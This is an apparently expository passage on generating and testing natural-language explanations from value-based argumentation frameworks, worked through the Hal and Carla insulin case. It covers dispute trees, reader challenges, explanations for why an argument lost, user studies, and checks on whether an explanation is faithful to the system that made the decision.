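Carla will find it hard to point out that nobody considered an ambulance if she can't read the explanation. An annotated tree, which keeps the failed attacks and gives the value comparison behind each attack, has the information she needs, but it is a specialist's diagram, and most readers will want sentences instead. *On Natural Language Generation of Formal Argumentation* (2017) notes that graphical models of argument are appealing but that people often need significant training to use them.

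### From the tree to a paragraph

We can write the text by working through the tree one branch at a time.

1. Begin with the verdict and the audience's ranking.
2. Write one sentence for each branch. Start with the objection and introduce the reply with "but".
3. Give the reason each attack succeeds or fails: one value ranks above the other, both arguments appeal to the same value, or the audience has not compared the two values.
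4. If several branches end with the same argument, give that argument one sentence of its own.
5. Add any failed attacks by the proponent's arguments. If the audience accepts both the attacker and its target, make this clear.

For the six-argument version of Hal's case with property ranked first, this gives the following text.

> The judge ranks property above life and finds that Hal was justified. Carla objects that it is wrong to infringe her property rights. This counts against Hal because property ranks above life, but he can answer it by compensating her, which also appeals to property. She also objects that he endangered her life. This counts because she and Hal both appeal to life, but compensation answers it too, because property ranks above life. For the same reason, the argument that even a Hal too poor to pay should be allowed the insulin, because no one should die of poverty,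 does not defeat the argument for compensation. Hal's claim also conflicts with the argument that poverty is no defence for theft, but the judge accepts both because property ranks above life.

The same comparison appears four times because it affects four attacks. The repetition is clumsy, but a reader who disagrees with the ranking can see everything that depends on it.

The short version gives only the deciding comparison: "Hal was justified because the judge ranks property above life." This is correct, since A wins under this ranking and loses under the opposite one, but it looks like a misprint because Hal's own argument appeals to life. The explanation is clearer when it includes the attack that would change the result: "Hal was justified because the judge ranks property above life, so compensation answers the danger to Carla."

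Fan and Toni make a similar division in their work on lean explanations. They intend the lean form for people who don't need to know how a system selects its decisions, and the dispute-tree form for people who do. They also show how to obtain the lean form from the dispute-tree form. Taking the short version from the tree is sensible here too, so that the two can't contradict each other.

An explanation can also be written as a dialogue. *Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) describes a system that draws a tree from a dialogue and then explains the result in natural language, as one agent persuading another that, for example, a certain person is a researcher. The dialogue format makes clear who raised each point without the repeated "Carla objects" in the paragraph above.

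### Four challenges and what each one changes

A reader can dispute a comparison, a value label, an attack or the absence of an argument. Each challenge requires a different edit to the framework. The table shows each edit applied separately to the six-argument version with property ranked first.

| What a reader might say | Edit | Arguments accepted afterwards | Does A win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A life matters more than property." | Reverse the ranking | B, D, E, F | no |
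| "Paying Carla back next week won't protect her tonight." | Remove C's attack on F | C, E, F | no |
| "Whether a poor man has to pay is a question about property." | Change D's label to property | A, C, E | yes, because E defeats D |
| "Carla had plenty of insulin." | Add G, with the value fact, and its attack on F | A, C, E, G | yes, under either ranking |

Reversing the ranking makes C's attack on F fail, so A loses. Oddly, this means Carla is the one who should argue before this judge that life matters more than property.

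The second edit doesn't change the ranking, but F now has no attacker and defeats A. If C's attack on F were simply deleted, later readers wouldn't know that anyone had thought compensation answered the danger. An extended argumentation framework allows arguments to attack attacks, so the reader's reason can be added as an argument against C's attack on F, which keeps the dispute visible.

Relabelling D changes the explanation but not the verdict. D's attack on C used to fail because property ranks above life. Now the two arguments have the same value and the attack succeeds, so the proponent has to answer D with E, that poverty is no defence for theft. The annotated tree grows from seven nodes to eleven, and the paragraph needs a new sentence. Removing E would not have affected A before the relabelling, but now it would let D defeat C, which would leave B and F unanswered. Two edits that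 each preserve the verdict can therefore reverse it together, so the program should recompute the whole tree after every edit, even when the verdict stays the same.

With G in the framework, A wins under both rankings, as it did before anyone raised F. A judge who ranks life first accepts A, B, D and G. The short version above is now wrong, because Hal's justification no longer depends on property ranking above life. It should read "Hal was justified whether life or property ranks higher, because Carla had plenty of insulin". Whether Hal must pay still depends on the ranking. A judge who has not compared life with property still can't accept A.

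Anyone may propose these edits, but different edits need different kinds of support. Carla can't change the judge's ranking by announcing her own. She can bring evidence about the insulin, or dispute a label using the critical questions that go with arguments about action. Modgil's *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* describes web applications that set out a policy proposal in this way and ask citizens whether they agree with challenges to its assumptions. It also reports that, in a system that helps clinicians argue about which patients should receive donated organs, the general questions were often too vague to help people write arguments, so the clinicians needed versions specific to medical actions and their safety. Carla would probably do better with "Could Hal have got insulin anywhere else?" than with "Is there another way to realise the goal?"

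Modgil draws on the psychologists Dan Sperber and Hugo Mercier, who argue that people reasoning alone tend to look for support for what they already believe and overlook objections, but reason better with others who want to find the right answer. If they are right, it would be better to show the explanation to both parties together than to rely on each to find gaps in it alone.

### Explaining why an argument lost

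Carla may care less about why Hal won than about why her own objection lost. Čyras and colleagues sort explanations by the question they answer: why a system reached an outcome, why it did not reach a different one, and how somebody could change the outcome. They find that work on symbolic reasoning deals mostly with the first two questions and not often with the third.

Fan and Toni's *On Explanations for Non-Acceptable Arguments* defines two kinds of explanation for an argument that belongs to no admissible set. In the *argument-view*, the explanation is a set of arguments whose removal would make the losing argument acceptable, and in the *attack-view* it is a set of attacks whose removal would do so. Either set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller subset of it would be enough.

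With property ranked first, Carla's argument B loses because C defeats it. The explanation is C under the argument-view and C's attack on B under the attack-view. She could contest C by arguing that Hal will never pay, or contest the attack by conceding that he will pay but denying that this excuses him for entering her house.

The two views can require different changes. In one of Fan and Toni's examples, two arguments attack a third and also attack each other. Suppose someone proposes a picnic on Saturday. One friend objects that it will rain all day, and another that it will be dry and dangerously hot. In the argument-view, both objections must be removed, because either one would rule out the picnic. In the attack-view, removing one attack is enough. If the picnic is beside a shaded lake, the heat is no longer an objection, and the forecast of a hot, dry day then counters the forecast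 of rain.

This difference matters to someone who wants to change the result. Fan and Toni point out that a new attack on every argument in an argument-view explanation will rescue the losing argument, but the same tactic can fail with an attack-view explanation. If the picnic host shows that the heat forecast is out of date, she only removes her best answer to the rain. To use an attack-view explanation, she has to show that the heat forecast doesn't count against her, without refuting the forecast.

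In a value-based framework, a new argument also needs a value that lets it defeat its target. D's attack on C fails for this judge, but "Hal has no money and no prospect of any" would have the value "fact", so it would defeat C, and A would lose.

Hal has the opposite problem before a judge who ranks life first. F defeats A, so on the defeat graph the argument-view gives him F and the attack-view gives him F's attack on A. Neither shows that C also attacks F, and would defeat it and save A if property ranked above life, because the defeat graph leaves out this failed attack too. To fix this, the explanation can list beside each of its arguments the recorded attacks on it that failed and the comparison that stopped them: "The danger to Carla counts against Hal because both appeal to life. Compensation would answer it if property ranked above life." Hal then knows that he can dispute the ranking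 or look for a new answer to F that carries the value life or fact.

Fan and Toni compute either kind of explanation by starting from a dispute tree that fails and cutting arguments or attacks out of it until it succeeds. Finding all the minimal sets requires every dispute tree for the argument. Using a single tree takes less work but can produce a longer list than necessary. In one of their examples, a tree gives two arguments to remove, but removing one of them would be enough because another tree uses a reply that only that argument attacks.

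### How people judge arguments about values

Fan and Toni leave tests with real users to future work. The studies below test whether people accept the arguments that a formal model accepts, or how people respond to other kinds of explanation. None of them tests value-based explanations with users.

The closest study is *Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people’s assessment of argument strength*, which reports four experiments with students in Bahía Blanca, Argentina. Two of the experiments used the insulin case, with a woman called Martina in Hal's place. In the first, 64 students read four arguments close to A, B, C and D. They chose which values each argument promoted, compared the values and picked the winning arguments.

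Of the students, 94% labelled B as property only, and 72% labelled A as life only. But only one student labelled C as property only, as Bench-Capon did, while 38% chose life only and 31% chose both values. (The paper's table gives 16% for property only, but the percentages for the other answers leave only 1.6%.) Hal's explanation says that compensation answers Carla "because the objection and the answer both appeal to property". This would have puzzled most of these students, so a reader needs to see the labels and be able to dispute them.

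D did worst. Nothing attacks it in the four-argument version, so the model accepts it under every ranking, but only 1% of the students picked it. In the second experiment, with 62 students, 4% did. The second questionnaire also asked whether an important argument was missing. Nineteen students wrote something, and eleven of them objected to D or argued that Martina had to replace the insulin. One suggested that Martina could phone Carla for permission. Several pointed out that Carla's life might be at risk too, which is argument F. So a fair number of people will supply missing arguments when asked, even with no training in argumentation theory.

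The third experiment is relevant to how to word a failed attack. Fifty-six students read an argument that X should be convicted because the evidence shows he was responsible, then a second argument that the police could not use the evidence because they had obtained it illegally. The second argument attacks the first and nothing attacks the second, so under Bench-Capon's definitions every audience should accept the second, and an audience that values evidence above legality should accept both. Yet 45% of the students chose only the first argument, 27% only the second and 14% both. Among those who labelled the arguments as expected and put evidence above legality, eight accepted only the first argument and one accepted both.

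These students seem to have treated a failed objection as one they should reject. A reader who learns that Carla's objection "failed because life ranks above property" may likewise conclude that the judge sees nothing wrong with taking her property, which is false. That is the reason for the fifth rule above. The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of students and one example, and some of the students may have thought the two arguments attacked each other.

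The experiments also compared the model with a much simpler one that ignores attacks and predicts that people pick the arguments whose values they prefer. The simpler model did about as well in the first experiment (72% of predictions correct against 70%), worse in the second (63% against 69%) and better in the third (60% against 49%). Some readers may therefore agree with an explanation because they like the value it mentions, without following the attacks. In the fourth experiment, 74 students judged two cases with the same structure, one leading to acquittal and the other to conviction. About a fifth of them ranked evidence and legality differently in the two cases. Recording an audience's ranking for the kind of case at hand would therefore be safer than reusing one from a different kind of case.

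### Preferences, replies and longer disputes

Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren, in *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans* (2014), tested preferences based on trust instead of values. Each of 161 people read one of eight short texts about a weather forecast, a political debate, a used car or a romance. In the basic texts, two speakers contradicted each other and the text gave a reason to trust the second more. Between 50% and 69% sided with the second speaker, as the formal theory predicted. The longer texts added an argument that cast doubt on the second speaker or on the reason for trusting her. Most people then said they couldn't tell who was right, again as predicted. The exception was the romance, where only 16% said so and 48% sided with the first speaker.

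People also gave the same preference different weight in different settings. Readers of the basic texts rated how relevant it was that one speaker was more trustworthy. The median rating was 6.5 out of 7 for the text about the car and 2 for the text about the romance, although the two texts had the same formal structure. Cerutti and colleagues suggest that people draw on what they already know about a subject. For example, one reader refused to choose between two weather forecasts because all forecasts are "notoriously inaccurate". With around twenty readers per text, these differences are only suggestive, but they are a reason to test an explanation in the setting where people will use it.

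Rahwan and colleagues (2010) found that when someone answers an attack on an argument, people accept the argument again, but less strongly than if nobody had attacked it. In Dung's theory, an argument whose attackers have been answered is as acceptable as one without attackers. If the result extends to explanations, an annotated tree could leave readers less convinced than a plain tree that hides the objections. That would be a poor reason to hide them, so a study that compared explanations by how well they convince people would be measuring the wrong thing.

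Most of these experiments used very small frameworks. Cramer and Guillaume (2019) used twelve, with three to eight arguments each, and showed participants both the text and a diagram of the attacks. The standards that best predicted people's judgements were the grounded extension, which matched a simpler strategy that some participants used, and CF2, which also accepts some arguments on cycles of attacks. The two agree when there are no cycles, and a complete ranking of the values normally leaves none in the defeat graph. These results are encouraging for value-based explanations of moderate size, but the participants didn't have to work out which attacks succeed for a given ranking.

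### Whether people want the explanations, and what they take from them

People like short explanations. In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 people in two groups compared pairs of explanations of scheduling decisions and said which was easier to understand and which they would be more likely to give to others. Both groups clearly preferred the shorter ones, and the preference grew with the difference in length. But people can find an explanation easy without understanding the decision. For example, "Hal was justified because the judge ranks property above life" is very short, but it doesn't tell the reader that anybody was in danger.

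Experts may not want a generated explanation. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts rated three types of generated argument for a diagnosis, including counterfactual arguments and arguments that rule out alternatives. In most cases they would not have used them to explain a decision to a colleague. The study also asked the experts to write their own short explanations for comparison. Asking judges to do the same would be a good way to improve the paragraph about Hal.

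A more worrying problem is that readers can draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support, which *Explanation Navigator* (2026) studies. In its interviews, giving people the explanation that did answer their question did not reliably correct their misreading of the first one. It then tested a tool that tells users what an explanation covers and directs them to others, using two common explanations of statistical predictions. Readers could make the same mistake with the short version of Hal's explanation by taking it to mean that he owes nothing. Adding "This does not settle whether Hal must pay" would at least mark the limit, although the interviews suggest that this sentence should come with the explanation rather than after it.

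*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a user study whose design would suit value-based explanations. The study randomly assigned 131 people to two versions of an explanation tool for planning, one of which used a language model, and paid each person a bonus based on the best result they reached. A study of Hal's case could measure how well readers can use an explanation, whether or not they like it, by giving one group the plain tree and another the annotated text, then paying people for correctly predicting what each of the four edits does to A.

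### Whether the explanation is true of whatever made the decision

An explanation that is correct for the framework can still misdescribe how the judge reached the decision. The theorems about dispute trees guarantee that A wins in the recorded framework, but not that the judge used that framework. The same problem arises with AI systems, and how serious it is depends on what the framework does in the system.

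In some systems, the framework determines the decision. The Alzheimer's system of Zeng and colleagues, for example, learns from patient data which findings should take priority. Zeng and colleagues prove that the decisions their method prefers are exactly those whose arguments are admissible. A doctor who disputes a priority is therefore disputing a rule the system uses, and editing that rule can change the diagnosis. The explanation still doesn't show why the data led to that priority.

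Other work translates an existing system into arguments. Liao, Anderson and Anderson did this for a value-driven agent, a program that chooses actions using ethical preferences learned from examples, so that the accepted arguments correspond to the actions it would choose. This correspondence shows that the explanation reaches the same outcome as the agent. To also show the agent's own reasons, the translation has to preserve the comparisons the agent makes when choosing.

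Language models can now supply the arguments too. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) calls for AI agents that reason with people instead of for them. It cites PeerArg, which combines language models with argumentation for peer review, and ArgRAG, which uses arguments with numerical strengths to explain answers based on retrieved documents. If a language model proposes A to F and a separate program computes the verdict, the tree correctly explains how the verdict follows from the arguments, but not why the model proposed those arguments, labels and attacks. If the model gives its verdict first and writes the arguments afterwards, the tree may be unrelated to how the model reached that verdict.

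To find out whether the explanation is true of the system, we would have to check several things.

- **The record.** The arguments, labels and ranking should exist before the decision, and the system should have access to them when it decides.
- **The edits.** We can change the case given to the system and see whether its decision changes as the framework predicts. With property ranked first, telling it that compensation would come too late to protect Carla should make Hal lose. Telling it that she had plenty of insulin should make no difference.
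- **Combined edits.** Telling the system to rank life first should make Hal lose, and adding that Carla had plenty of insulin should make him win again.
- **Irrelevant changes.** The decision should stay the same if we change the names or the order of the arguments.
- **The wording.** If a language model turns the tree into text, every attack and comparison in the text should match one in the tree, and the text should not omit any that decided the result.

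Edits that should reverse the decision are the most informative, because a system that always finds for Hal would pass every test in which the framework predicts no change. A system that passes all the tests might still reach its answers in a different way. Testing more cases makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the system's internal computation is available, someone can also check whether it uses the comparison.

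Leofante and colleagues (2024) argue that a contestable AI system has to do more than explain its decisions. It also has to assess the grounds on which people contest them, and revise how it decides when those people are right. Carla's successful challenge to C's attack on F therefore has to change the system that makes the decisions. If it changes only the framework used to write explanations, the system will decide the next case as it decided hers.
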